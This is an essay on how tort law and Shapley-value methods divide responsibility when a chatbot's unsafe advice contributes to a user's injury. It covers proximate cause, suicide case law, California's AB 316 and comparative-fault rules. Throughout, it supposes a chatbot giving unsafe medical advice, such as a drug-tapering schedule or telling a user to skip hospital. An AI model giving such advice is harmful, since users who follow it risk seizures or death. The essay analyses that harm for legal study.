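The interaction part is the 13 points of harm that appear only when both parties act badly, which is more than two-thirds of the total in the example. The symmetry assumption alone determines how to divide it. The model and the user get equal shares because neither could have produced any of the 13 points without the other. Their shares would still be equal if the developer had ignored a hundred complaints about the same reply, or if the user's pharmacist had warned her that morning.

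Game theorists can drop symmetry and give each contributor a weight. In the resulting weighted Shapley value, each party still bears what it would have caused alone, and the weights divide the rest. If the model's weight is *w*, a number from 0 to 1, its share is

(1 + 13w) / 19

A weight of ½ gives the same 39% as before. At a weight of 0, the model bears only its own point, or 5% of the harm. At a weight of 1, it bears 14 points, or 74%. The risks in the table are the same in all three cases, so even perfect data could not determine where the model's share falls between 5% and 74%.

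The shares also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is no chatbot, a user who acts alone has a 10% risk, so her conduct alone adds 9 points to the background risk. The unsafe reply still adds 1 point for a user who checks with her doctor, and the interaction part shrinks to 9 points. Equal weights now give the model 5.5 points and the user 13.5, or 29% and 71%. Putting all the weight on the model would raise its share to 53%.

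All these figures assume that the user's decision is independent of the reply. But some of the invented users act alone only because the reply was unsafe, and would have called a doctor after a sound one. A sound reply lowers such a user's risk to 1%, because she then makes the call. Her readiness to act alone does no harm without the unsafe reply, so the interaction part grows to 18 points. With equal weights, the model gets 10 points (53%) and the user gets 9 (47%). An analyst therefore has to know how this user would have responded to better advice before applying the formula.

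### A rule for the baseline

Mu and Najib use a rule instead of choosing a baseline. They hold fixed what a coalition's members actually did, and the coalition's value is the lowest probability of harm that everyone outside it could have achieved.

In their snowy-junction example, neither self-driving car braked, so the value for both together is 1. If only the first car's conduct is fixed, the second one brakes, and it fails to stop 60% of the time, which gives 0.6. If only the second car's conduct is fixed, the first one brakes and fails 20% of the time, which gives 0.2. If both brake, they crash only when both fail to stop, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The shares are then

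- first car: ½[(0.6 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.2)] = 0.64
- second car: ½[(0.2 − 0.12) + (1 − 0.6)] = 0.24

The two cars' shares add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The interaction part is 0.32, which is split equally between the cars. The first car's share is larger because it adds more on its own. It had better brakes for the conditions, so its failure to use them contributed more to the harm.

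If both cars had braked and still crashed, each would have zero responsibility. A developer would also have zero responsibility if its model gave a sound reply and the user called her doctor but had a seizure anyway.

In the drug table, the rule uses the sound reply as the model's baseline, because its 6% risk is lower than the 10% risk with no chatbot. The shares are again 39% and 61%, and the developer can no longer compare an unsafe reply with silence. The result also depends on what the user was able to do. If she had no doctor to call and could only act alone, she could not have lowered the risk further. The attributable value is then the 14 points between 6% and 20%, all of which are assigned to the model.

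Somebody still has to list what each party could have done, and each addition to the list can change the shares. For example, a developer might have been able to build a model that never discusses doses, and a user might have been able to borrow the money for an appointment.

The rule also weakens additivity, as Mu and Najib show with an outcome and its opposite. One of the two is bound to happen, so nobody is responsible for "one or the other", even though somebody may be responsible for whichever occurs. They state that additivity survives for avoidable outcomes that can't happen together, but it also seems to require that the same precautions work best against both. For example, staying on a drug prevents seizures but prolongs its side effects, so the best conduct for avoiding one harm may be the worst for avoiding the other.

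Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility, which they regard as an extremely complex subject without a consensus.

### From shares to damages

Judges faced problems of this shape long before chatbots. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, study injuries in which one party causes some damage and later parties make it worse. They call these sequential liability games. Suppose the first party causes damage d₁, and the second aggravates it by d₂. The second party would have caused nothing without the first, so all of d₂ is an interaction part. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the parties pay

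- first party: d₁ + w₁d₂
- second party: w₂d₂

Their main illustration is the English case *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on a forecourt that her employer, the bank, had negligently failed to maintain. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee. The bank settled her whole claim and sought a contribution from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, and the trust for the other 75%. The bank's share was therefore £81,947 and the trust's £84,006, the same split that the weighted Shapley value gives with weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

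Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American tort law by the American Law Institute. It recommends that a jury first divide the damage by causation, separating out any part that only some of the parties caused. For each part that can't be divided further, the jury then assigns percentages of responsibility to the parties who caused it.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a driver negligently hits a guardrail, a defective latch lets the passenger's door open, and the passenger is thrown out. The jury works out how badly the passenger would have been hurt with the door closed, and the driver alone is liable for that much of the injury. The driver and the manufacturer then share liability for the additional injury according to their responsibility for it. In Ferey and Dehez's terms, the causal step determines the values of the coalitions and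 the responsibility step determines the weights.

Courts' divisions do match the weighted Shapley value, but partly because the weights can be chosen to fit any acceptable judgment. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. With two parties, an objection is possible only if one pays more than it added to the harm, which leaves the other paying less than it would have caused alone. Describing a court's division as a weighted Shapley value therefore means that the court stayed within those limits.

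This does give a way to check a verdict. In the drug example, the limits for the model's share are 1 and 14 points. A jury that puts 30% of the blame on the developer gives it 5.7 of the 19 points, which implies a weight of (5.7 − 1) / 13, or 36%. A jury that puts 80% on the developer gives it 15.2 points, which is more than the unsafe reply added, so the developer would have grounds to object.

But the check works only if a court accepts portions of risk as portions of damage. Mrs Webb had two injuries, each with its own monetary value, whereas the user in the drug example has one seizure, and nobody can identify the part of it that she would have caused alone. A court following the Restatement might well treat the seizure as indivisible and go straight to percentages of responsibility. Ferey and Dehez suggest using expected damage for diseases caused by asbestos, with figures from epidemiological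 models. The same approach could justify using risks for a chatbot, but it is a proposal and not the rule they found in the cases.

A sequence of separate injuries would fit better. Suppose a user stops her tablets without consulting anyone and has a seizure that costs her $20,000. A chatbot tells her she needn't go to hospital, and a second seizure adds $50,000. The hospital that finally admits her makes a mistake that adds $30,000. With equal weights, everyone who contributed to an injury shares its cost equally:

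| | First seizure | Second seizure | Hospital's mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | $20,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| Developer | – | $25,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Hospital | – | – | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Under the Shapley value, nobody pays for damage that happened before they became involved. Ferey and Dehez compare it with three other rules and find that only the Shapley value makes each party's bill independent of earlier damage. One of the other rules would lower the hospital's bill if the second seizure had been more expensive, which is hard to justify. Ferey and Dehez accept that fair shares may not create the best incentives.

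### When one contributor is the victim

Most of this theory concerns wrongdoers dividing damages they owe to someone else. Ferey and Dehez allow the victim to be one of the players, which reduces her compensation by her own share. In the sequence above, the user would recover $45,000 of her $100,000 loss.

The formula is the same when the victim is one of the players, but efficiency no longer guarantees her full compensation. The shares still add up to the whole loss, but she now bears one of them herself, and it may be most of the loss. The background risk also becomes important. The Shapley value divided 19 of the 20 points in the drug example. If the remaining point stays with the user, the developer pays 7.5/20 of the loss, or 37.5%, instead of 7.5/19, or 39%.

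Equal weights are also harder to defend. Two careless drivers who injure a pedestrian have both broken a duty to her. A user who takes a risk with her own health has broken no such duty to the developer, so it isn't obvious that her share of the interaction part should equal the developer's. The formula allows a larger weight on either party. One could argue for putting it on the developer, because it can study thousands of similar conversations, or on the user, if she knew from experience what happened when she missed her tablets.

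An American case shows how much this can matter. A ship's crew negligently started a fire while the ship was tied up at a dock. The dock's operator negligently sent the ship away before the fire was out, and the fire did further damage. The court made the operator pay for all the further damage, which amounts to giving the shipowner a weight of zero. According to Ferey and Dehez, a note to the Restatement criticises the decision because there would have been no further damage without the crew's negligence. The Restatement's approach would divide liability for the further damage between the shipowner and the operator.

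The victim should be a player only if she did something wrong. If acting alone was reasonable for her, perhaps because no doctor would see her for months, her conduct should be treated as part of the background facts. The developer is then responsible for all 14 points that the unsafe reply added, instead of 7.5. Someone has to make this judgment about fault before calculating the shares.

### Contribution is not fault

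A more general objection is that the Shapley value measures only how much each party added to the harm. Suppose one developer tested its model for a year and another released the same model untested. If both models give the same unsafe reply to the same user, both developers get 7.5 points, though most people would blame the developer that skipped testing more.

Ferey and Dehez answer that this is the purpose of the weights. The equal-weight value is a benchmark for causal contribution, and a judge can depart from it to reflect misconduct. This reply usefully keeps cause and fault separate, but it means the formula determines less of the split. In the drug example, the causal analysis settles 6 of the 19 points and the weights settle the other 13. When neither party could have done any harm without the other, the weights settle the whole split, so the Shapley value is whatever percentages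 the judge thinks fair.

The formula is more useful when each party could have done a good deal of harm alone. If the user acting alone after a sound reply had raised the risk by 15 points instead of 5, the interaction part would have been only 3 points, and the model's share would have stayed between 5% and 21% whatever weights were used to divide that part.

### Who counts as a contributor

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the parties. In the pond example, the two small polluters bear a third of the loss between them. If they merged into one firm that poured in the same 60 units, their share would rise to half, because neither the merged firm nor the large polluter could kill the fish alone.

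Something similar happens when the developer is two companies, one that trained the model and one that runs the app. Suppose the reply is unsafe only if the training was poor and the app's filter also failed. The user's decision still adds 5 points alone, but the 13 points of interaction now require three failures. With equal weights, each party gets a third of those 13 points. The two companies together bear 9.67 points and the user 9.33, so her share drops from 61% to 49%.

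Now suppose either company's failure alone would have made the reply unsafe. If the user's decision comes first, it adds 5 points, and if it comes second or third, it adds 18. The average is 13.67, so her share rises to 72%, even though her conduct and her risk are the same in every version.

Adding a person has an even larger effect. Suppose the user is a teenager, and a parent who noticed the untouched tablets could have brought the risk back down to 1% whatever the other two did. The parent's inattention does no harm alone, but none of the 19-point increase in risk can occur without it.

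| Who counts | Developer or companies | User | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and user | 39% | 61% | – |
| Two companies, both of which had to fail, and user | 51% | 49% | – |
| Two companies, either of which could fail, and user | 28% | 72% | – |
| Developer, user and parent | 25% | 36% | 39% |

The parent, who only failed to notice something, gets the largest share. A developer would therefore have a strong incentive to name everyone who might have stepped in, such as a school, a pharmacist or a friend who saw the messages.

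One remedy is to divide the harm first between the user and the two companies, treated as one contributor, and then to divide the companies' part between the two of them. The user's share stays at 61% however many companies were involved. This method suits companies that can settle their own shares by contract. It is less clear whether a parent and a teenager belong on the same side. The developer's share is 37% if they do and 25% if they don't. The parent would also count only if they had done something wrong, which should exclude many of the people a developer might name.

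### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) starts with the blame of a whole group and then divides it among the group's members. It returns to the overfishing example, now with 100 fishermen and a lake whose fish die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish.

One way to measure a group's blame is by how far its members could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, discounted for the difficulty of doing so. Fishermen who overfish, for example, have little blame as a group if no two of them speak the same language, because coordination is nearly impossible, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. The Shapley value then gives each fisherman a share of the group's blame. The same calculation could apply to AI companies that each say a competitor would have given the same bad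 advice. Their joint blame would depend on how easily they could have agreed on a common standard for questions about stopping medication.

The shares depend heavily on what people believe. In another example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone agrees should pass. One member thinks that changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000 units and that social pressure could have changed other votes. Given her beliefs and costs, the group's blame is 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If a colleague has the same beliefs but could have switched for 500 units, the group's blame stays at 0.390 and the colleague's own is 0.120. A third member thinks social pressure would have worked less well. Compared with the first member's figures, this lowers the group's blame to 0.317 and raises the individual's to 0.079, because a single vote matters more when persuasion is weak.

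Figures based on different people's beliefs are not shares of a single total. A developer and a user have very different beliefs about how often a reply is wrong, so an analyst who wants shares has to pick one set of beliefs for both. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that these could be society's view of what a reasonable party would have believed. Their model allows each party only one action, so it cannot represent a conversation, and it does not measure how far anyone departed from a legal standard.

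Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared such blame to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and no ingredient is responsible for a definite percentage of it. Friedenberg and Halpern think Cooper would reject the efficiency axiom.

According to another objection, people can be more or less responsible, but their responsibility isn't a share of a fixed total. Suppose two companies' chatbots give a user the same unsafe schedule, and either reply alone would have convinced her. With the risks in the drug example, the Shapley value assigns each company 14% of the harm, although it would have assigned 39% to a single company. Yet each company did exactly what it would have done without the other, and its reply was just as capable of causing the seizure. On this view,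 a party's responsibility depends on its own conduct and how that conduct is connected to the outcome, so two parties can both be fully responsible.

The objection is weaker when neither cause was enough alone. The unsafe reply did most of its damage in combination with the user's decision to act without consulting anyone, so it makes some sense to call the reply only part of the cause. But it would equally be only part of the cause if the other part had been bad luck, such as a doctor's phone line being out of order, and the developer would not be more to blame in that case just because nobody else shared the blame.

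The Shapley value is therefore hard to defend as an account of moral blame. Damages are different because their total is fixed. If the user lost $100,000, her compensation should not exceed that, and whatever the developer doesn't pay falls on her or someone else. Even joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one defendant, doesn't let her collect it twice. Friedenberg and Halpern note that this rule could suggest that each defendant is fully to blame. They think it more likely that who pays under the law also depends on things other than blame, and that blame matters again when the defendant who paid seeks contributions from the rest. A court could therefore leave 61% of a loss with a user without finding that her conduct was worse than the developer's.

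## Proximate cause: which causes the law counts

Shares of blame matter only if the developer is liable, and a court decides that first. The hypothetical user, who stopped taking her tablets on a chatbot's advice and had a seizure, must succeed on four questions before the court divides her loss.

| Question | In the drug case |
|---|---|
| Duty | Did the developer owe this user reasonable care? |
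| Breach or defect | Was the developer careless, or was the chatbot a defective product? |
| Factual cause | Would she probably have avoided the seizure if the reply had been sound? |
| Proximate cause | Is her seizure the kind of result a developer should answer for? |
| Division | What percentage falls on the developer, and what percentage on her? |

Duty is often the easiest element of negligence to establish. Whitfield & Eddy's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may exempt a whole class of cases for policy reasons.

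A probability of exactly 50% is not enough to prove factual cause, according to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the model instructions that the state's judges read to jurors. Jurors normally decide proximate cause too, but a judge can decide it when the facts allow only one reasonable answer.

Under the council's *CACI No. 1207B. Strict Liability*, jurors assign percentages only after finding that several people's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. They give each of those people a percentage, which must total 100 together, and work out the total damages separately. A developer that wins on proximate cause therefore pays nothing, even if its Shapley value would have been 39% of the harm.

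### Why some causes don't count

Every injury has countless factual causes. For example, the user would not have had her seizure if her parents had never met. Courts therefore have to limit which causes count, and Severson & Werson, a law firm, summarises a 2018 California case in which a court did so. A car accident in 2004 left a man dependent on a motorised scooter. In 2011 a driver failed to give way to him at a pedestrian crossing, and he died. A failure to warn before the first accident may have been a but-for cause of his death, since he might otherwise not have been on the scooter. The court held that the failure to warn was not a proximate cause, because the second accident was not a foreseeable result of it and the second driver's negligence was a more direct cause.

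The word "proximate" is misleading. According to the online casebook H2O, the cause that counts is often not the nearest in space or time, and courts are asking who should be responsible. The Restatement (Third) uses "scope of liability" instead.

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether proximate cause is a factual question. *Proximate Cause Explained* describes a dispute between formalists, who think a proximate cause is just what people ordinarily call a cause, and realists, who think judges who use the term are making a moral judgment about responsibility. If the realists are right, even a complete chat log and a perfect causal model would not be enough to answer the question.

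*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) treats proximate cause as a defence, in which the defendant argues that someone or something else was the nearer cause. On this account, a court should trace backwards from the injury until it reaches a cause that bears the responsibility. In the drug case, it would reach the user's decision before the chatbot's reply. The developer would argue that the court should stop at her decision, and the user would argue that the reply misled her into making it.

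### Foreseeability, risk and substantial factors

The most familiar test is foreseeability, or whether a reasonable developer could have expected harm of this general kind. The developer need not have foreseen the details, but someone must choose how generally to describe the harm. Almost any bad reply could foreseeably lead to "an injury", but none could foreseeably lead to "a seizure on a Tuesday, nine weeks into a taper". Zipursky (2009) criticizes the term's "accordion-like meaning" and points out that it is used in duty and breach as well as in proximate cause.

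The Restatement (Third) uses a risk standard instead. Under its section 29, which Garmisa (2021) quotes, a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Suppose the unsafe reply includes a tapering schedule, and another car hits the user's while she is driving to a shop to buy a pill cutter. She would not have made the trip without the reply, and accidents are a foreseeable risk of driving. But the schedule is unsafe because of the risk of seizures, not the risk of a collision on the way to the shop, so the developer is not liable for the crash. If she has a seizure at the wheel two weeks later, the developer may well be liable.

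A court that used foreseeability would probably reach the same results by describing the harm more narrowly, but the risk standard has the advantage of giving a reason for the narrower description. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), excerpted in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, the US Supreme Court linked both tests to the single purpose of excluding results so weakly connected to the conduct that they are better described as chance.

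California's "substantial factor" instruction mostly concerns factual cause rather than proximate cause. Jurors decide whether a reasonable person would consider the conduct to have contributed to the harm, and whether its contribution was more than remote or trivial. The conduct must usually also pass the but-for test, except when two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm, as with the chatbot and the web forum.

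Defendants have used the word "substantial" to argue that a but-for cause was too small to count. The Judicial Council of California notes that the state's Supreme Court regards this as a misuse that undermines comparative fault. Even "a very minor force" counts if it caused harm. A developer whose chatbot's reply played a small part should therefore expect a small share of the liability rather than none.

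### Later acts

Much of the argument in a chatbot case is about what happened after the chatbot replied. The user or somebody else did something that led more directly to the injury, and the developer argues that this act was a superseding cause.

Most later acts don't relieve the first wrongdoer of liability, because guarding against them is often the reason for taking care. A security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Likewise, under the older Restatement (Second), a later act, even a crime, doesn't end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless.

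In the drug case, the later act is the user's decision to stop without calling a doctor. An unsafe tapering schedule is dangerous largely because people may follow it without checking. Her decision is therefore unlikely to count as a superseding cause, although a jury can still reduce her award if she was careless.

A defendant can avoid liability by blaming a third party's later misconduct, but under the council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must show, among other things, that a reasonable person would consider that misconduct highly unusual or extraordinary. Florida, where some of the chatbot suits began, has used wording more favorable to claimants. FormsWorkflow (2013) reproduces an instruction under which a defendant whose conduct contributed substantially to the injury can be liable if either the later cause or the injury itself was reasonably foreseeable.

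### Suicide

For a long time, courts treated suicide as a special case. English common law made it a felony, and the Crown confiscated the dead person's goods. When American families later sued people whose wrongs had led to a suicide, courts generally held that the suicide was an independent act that broke the chain of causation. The leading case was the US Supreme Court's 1881 decision in *Scheffer v. Washington City Railroad*.

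In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), the California Court of Appeal abandoned the blanket rule in that state. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had made threats and accusations to humiliate him in front of friends, relatives and business associates, and that he became disturbed and killed himself. The trial court dismissed their complaint. The appeal judges suspected that the rule came partly from the belief that suicide was a crime, which it had never been in California. They let the family amend the complaint and set different rules for intended and careless harm.

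If the defendants intended to cause serious distress, and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, they are liable. It doesn't matter whether they could have foreseen the death or whether Tate knew what he was doing, and his negligence is no defence.

If a defendant was only careless, a suicide breaks the chain of causation when the person could have decided against it, but not when the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Some courts had applied this exception only to people who did not understand what they were doing. The judges thought this too narrow, because someone can understand an act and still be unable to resist it. They drew on a pension case in which a man who may ordinarily have behaved rationally killed himself some nine years after an injury.

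The judges also noted cases in which the defendant owed the dead person a special duty. A hospital that failed to guard a patient at risk could be liable even for a voluntary suicide. A saloonkeeper could be too, under laws that let a family sue over the sale of too much alcohol.

*Tate* left open whether a careless defendant could be liable for a truly voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. A California appeal court at least partly answered this in *Green v. Healthcare Services* (2021), summarised in Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient's suicide* (2026). Jeffrey Green said he was not suicidal when he entered a drug rehabilitation centre, but later wrote that he would be suicidal if he left. A psychologist concluded that he was not suicidal and placed him under observation, and he killed himself shortly afterwards. The jury awarded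 his mother $3.9 million and attributed 65% of the negligence to the centre and 35% to Green.

The centre appealed because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider suicide as a superseding cause, and it lost. In finding the centre negligent, the jury had necessarily found that the suicide was foreseeable, and a foreseeable suicide could not be a superseding cause. On this reasoning, the dead person's choice affects how fault is divided but doesn't defeat the claim. A court could still limit the decision to defendants like the centre, which had taken Green into its care.

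None of these routes fits chatbot cases well. A family can rarely show that a company meant to cause distress. To prove an uncontrollable impulse, the family needs evidence of the user's state of mind at the time of death, and the developer may argue that calm, organised messages show free choice. The pension case suggests that such messages don't conclusively prove it.

A developer doesn't have custody of its users as a hospital does of its patients, but a company that invites people to confide in its product every night, and can detect signs of a crisis, is in a different position from a stranger. Foreseeability looks like the most promising route to liability if the user had told the chatbot about the danger, though a court would still have to apply the reasoning in *Green* outside residential care.

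### Another person's crime

When a user attacks someone else, the developer can blame the user, who chose to commit the crime. Courts once treated a later crime as a superseding cause almost automatically. The council's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) now requires the defendant to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that another person would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act.

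The notes to the instruction quote a more specific standard, under which the crime must involve a particular, foreseeable hazard to a member of a foreseeable class. General knowledge that some users are violent would hardly be enough. A conversation identifies both the hazard and the victim if a user names a person he intends to attack and asks for help, but it identifies neither if he only asks when a building is busiest.

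A Colorado appeal court combined foreseeability with the risk standard in a case about a man who came to the rescue of someone to whom a taxi company owed a duty. The court reasoned that even an intentional crime does not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the risks to be expected (as recounted in Colorado Supreme Court, 2024).

Product claims may call for a different approach. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw concrete at a truck, and the claimants alleged that a badly designed windshield contributed to a death. The California Court of Appeal held that the jury should not have received the instruction on later crimes. The attacker had not taken advantage of a situation the manufacturer created, and the windshield's angle was not his reason for throwing the concrete. A chatbot developer might likewise lose the benefit of that instruction.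 But the comparison is weaker if the user exploited the alleged defect, for example by getting help that a better-designed chatbot would have refused.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argue that the Restatement (Third) goes too far by treating someone who creates the opportunity for another person's wrong much like someone who injures the victim directly. Their concern has some force for a product with a vast number of users, because a developer that had to pay for every foreseeable misuse would come close to insuring the public against harm by its customers. The breach requirement reduces this problem, since the victim must also show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against the misuse.

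### How close is a chatbot to the harm?

Four law scholars make the case for developers in Techdirt's *Human Problems*. They point out that suicide has no single cause. Trauma, isolation, money troubles, poor access to care and a gun in the home can all contribute. They accept that a chatbot may sometimes pass the but-for test, but they think most claims will fail on proximate cause because chatbots are general-purpose tools, much of the relevant content comes from the user's own behaviour, and research has not established that technology use directly causes suicide.

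Courts have also been reluctant to hold publishers liable for what people do after encountering published ideas. For example, a federal court in Connecticut dismissed a product liability claim by a mother who blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court held that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the harm came from the ideas the game expressed.

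Under the council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor can't avoid responsibility just because something else was one too. The user's depression or isolation may justify giving the developer a small share of the blame, but not a share of zero unless the user would have died anyway. Research on averages also can't show what caused a particular death, as Tian and Pearl's drug example illustrates.

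The comparison with publishing is even weaker. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) contrasts a chatbot that has a "personality" with a library book. A chatbot composes each reply for one user, often after she has disclosed her fears and plans, while a book has the same words for every reader and its author never learns that one of them is in danger. If the user's messages made the danger obvious, a court need not ask whether some unknown reader might be vulnerable.

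In a negligence case, it is usually enough that the developer should have foreseen the risk, even if it had no actual knowledge of it. The developer therefore gains little by answering that none of its employees was reading the conversation. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that such conversations are rare, but that does not help the developer much either. If one conversation in 100,000 involved suicidal thinking and a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, its developer could expect 1,000 such conversations daily. The scholars' argument is strongest when the user hid the danger or the chatbot's contribution was brief and general.

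### Blaming the AI itself

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The rule excludes part of the argument that the model was the later actor. A developer might make that argument because nobody at the company wrote the reply and perhaps nobody could have predicted it.

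The law was mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt in Canada, where an airline told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence it allowed, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final text preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and allows evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

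In the drug case, the developer can therefore still argue that the user would have stopped her tablets anyway, that the seizure was unforeseeable, that her decision was a superseding cause or that most of the fault was hers. It just can't argue that the model was an independent wrongdoer. The user still has to prove every element of her claim.

The law will be difficult to apply when the developer describes a chatbot's reply as a freak event. The developer may offer evidence that no reasonable testing would have revealed the problem, because that concerns foreseeability, but may not argue that the model did it on its own. A lawyer could present much the same facts either way. Judges could separate the two by asking whether the evidence concerns what the company could have known and done. Even then, the statute doesn't control how jurors think about blame. In the mock-jury experiment, many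 participants who had to take blame away from the AI gave some of it to the victim or the user.

AB 316 also leaves three issues that can end a claim before a court divides the loss. Strict product liability applies only to products, and Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. The decision cited for this, however, is a California tax case from 1984. In *Garcia*, a suicide case in Florida, the judge allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a developer that relies on it has to argue that someone else provided the information in a chatbot's replies. The First Amendment would probably defeat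 most of these tort claims if it protects chatbot output, as Calvert believes it does. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech.

### A cut-off or a sliding scale

Proximate cause is a yes-or-no test, whereas the Shapley value and the other graded methods produce a number. If the user in the drug case lost $100,000 and a jury would put 39% of the fault on the developer, she recovers $39,000 if she narrowly wins on proximate cause and nothing if she narrowly loses. The difference is larger when several defendants are jointly liable, because a company that narrowly loses on proximate cause may have to pay the whole award.

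In *Partial Liability*, the philosopher Kaiserman (2017) argues that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. In his view, tort law exists to correct wrongs, so someone who contributed 40% to a wrongful loss should correct 40% of it. On this view, proximate cause is a crude version of the same idea, making a defendant fully liable if its contribution is above some threshold and not liable at all if it is below.

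Kaiserman measures a cause's contribution by dividing the probability of the harm given that cause by the sum of these probabilities for all the causes. In the invented figures, the average risk after an unsafe reply was 12.8%. If half of all replies are unsafe, the average risk for people who act alone is 15.3%, so the model's share is 12.8 / (12.8 + 15.3), or 46%. If only one reply in 100 is unsafe, most people who act alone have received sound advice, so their average risk falls to 6.3% and the model's share rises to 67%.

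A developer that made its chatbot much safer would thus bear a larger share of each remaining injury, though there would be far fewer injuries. Kaiserman lets the context determine which possibilities the calculation includes, so a court could choose a different range. He accepts that policy may influence this choice, so his method does not remove policy from the decision.

Kaiserman also faces the objection that if two companies contributed to an injury and one is bankrupt, the victim loses that company's share of the compensation. He agrees that this is unfair but thinks the state should make up the loss, because the solvent company has already corrected its own part of the wrong. In a country where the state won't pay, an injured user would still lose the bankrupt company's share.

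Another problem is that proximate cause depends on the kind of harm as well as the size of the contribution. In the pill-cutter example, the unsafe reply slightly raised the chance of a collision by sending the user out in her car. On a sliding scale, the developer would owe a tiny part of her damages, and so might anyone else whose carelessness had affected when she left home. Under the risk standard, the developer owes nothing, because the risk of a collision was not what made the reply unsafe. Degrees of contribution could replace the cut-off in disputes about how much a reply mattered, but a court would still have to exclude harms of the wrong kind.

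## Contributory fault: how the injured person's conduct reduces the award

A developer that loses on proximate cause can still reduce what it pays, sometimes to nothing, by proving that the user was careless about her own safety. The size of the reduction depends largely on where she sues.

### Three rules for the same fault

Under the old American rule, any carelessness by the injured person defeated the claim. The rule came from an English decision of 1809. *Li v. Yellow Cab Co*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1975, shows how it worked. One night in 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles. A taxi came over a hill at an unsafe speed, entered the junction on a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found that both drivers had been negligent, so Li got nothing.

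Courts made an exception when the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the harm. A user who described the early signs of a seizure to a chatbot and got no warning might have relied on that exception.

The California judges replaced the bar on recovery with "pure" comparative fault, which reduces the award by the injured person's percentage of fault, however large. They thought that parties should be liable in proportion to their fault. They also noted that jurors often ignored the old rule and reduced the damages instead. A few states, including Alabama and Virginia, kept the bar.

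Many other states chose a cut-off at about half. Florida's Supreme Court adopted the pure rule in 1973, two years before California's did, but the legislature added a cut-off in 2023. The statute, which appears in the Florida Senate's *Comparative fault* (2026), bars recovery by a party "greater than 50 percent at fault" for her own harm, and it covers product claims as well as negligence.

Suppose the user in the drug example lost $100,000, and the jury assigns fault by the Shapley shares, 61% to her and 39% to the developer. Another jury thinks the developer behaved worse and assigns it 70% of the interaction part. The developer then bears 1 + 0.7 × 13 = 10.1 of the 19 points, or 53%, and the user bears 47%.

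| Rule | Award if the user is 61% at fault | Award if the user is 47% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault (California) | $39,000 | $53,000 |
| Bar above 50% (Florida) | $0 | $53,000 |

If the user would have called her doctor after a sound reply, her share is also 47% with equal weights. In Florida, evidence about what she would have done could therefore keep her from losing her whole claim.

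A small change in the weights can have the same effect. If the jury puts 65% of the interaction part on the developer, the developer's share is 49.7% and it pays nothing. At 66%, its share is 50.4% and it pays $50,400. The California judges rejected a cut-off for this reason, saying that it only moved the "lottery" of the old rule elsewhere. In Wisconsin, a similar cut-off had led to numerous appeals over whether the two sides were equally negligent.

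The main argument for a cut-off is that someone more at fault should not recover from someone less at fault. This argument has some force when two drivers endangered each other, but less when one party endangered many people and the other only herself.

Florida exempts medical negligence from its cut-off. A patient who was 61% at fault for following a doctor's bad advice could still recover $39,000 from the doctor. A user who followed the same advice from a chatbot would probably recover nothing, because the exemption refers to a chapter of Florida law written for health care providers.

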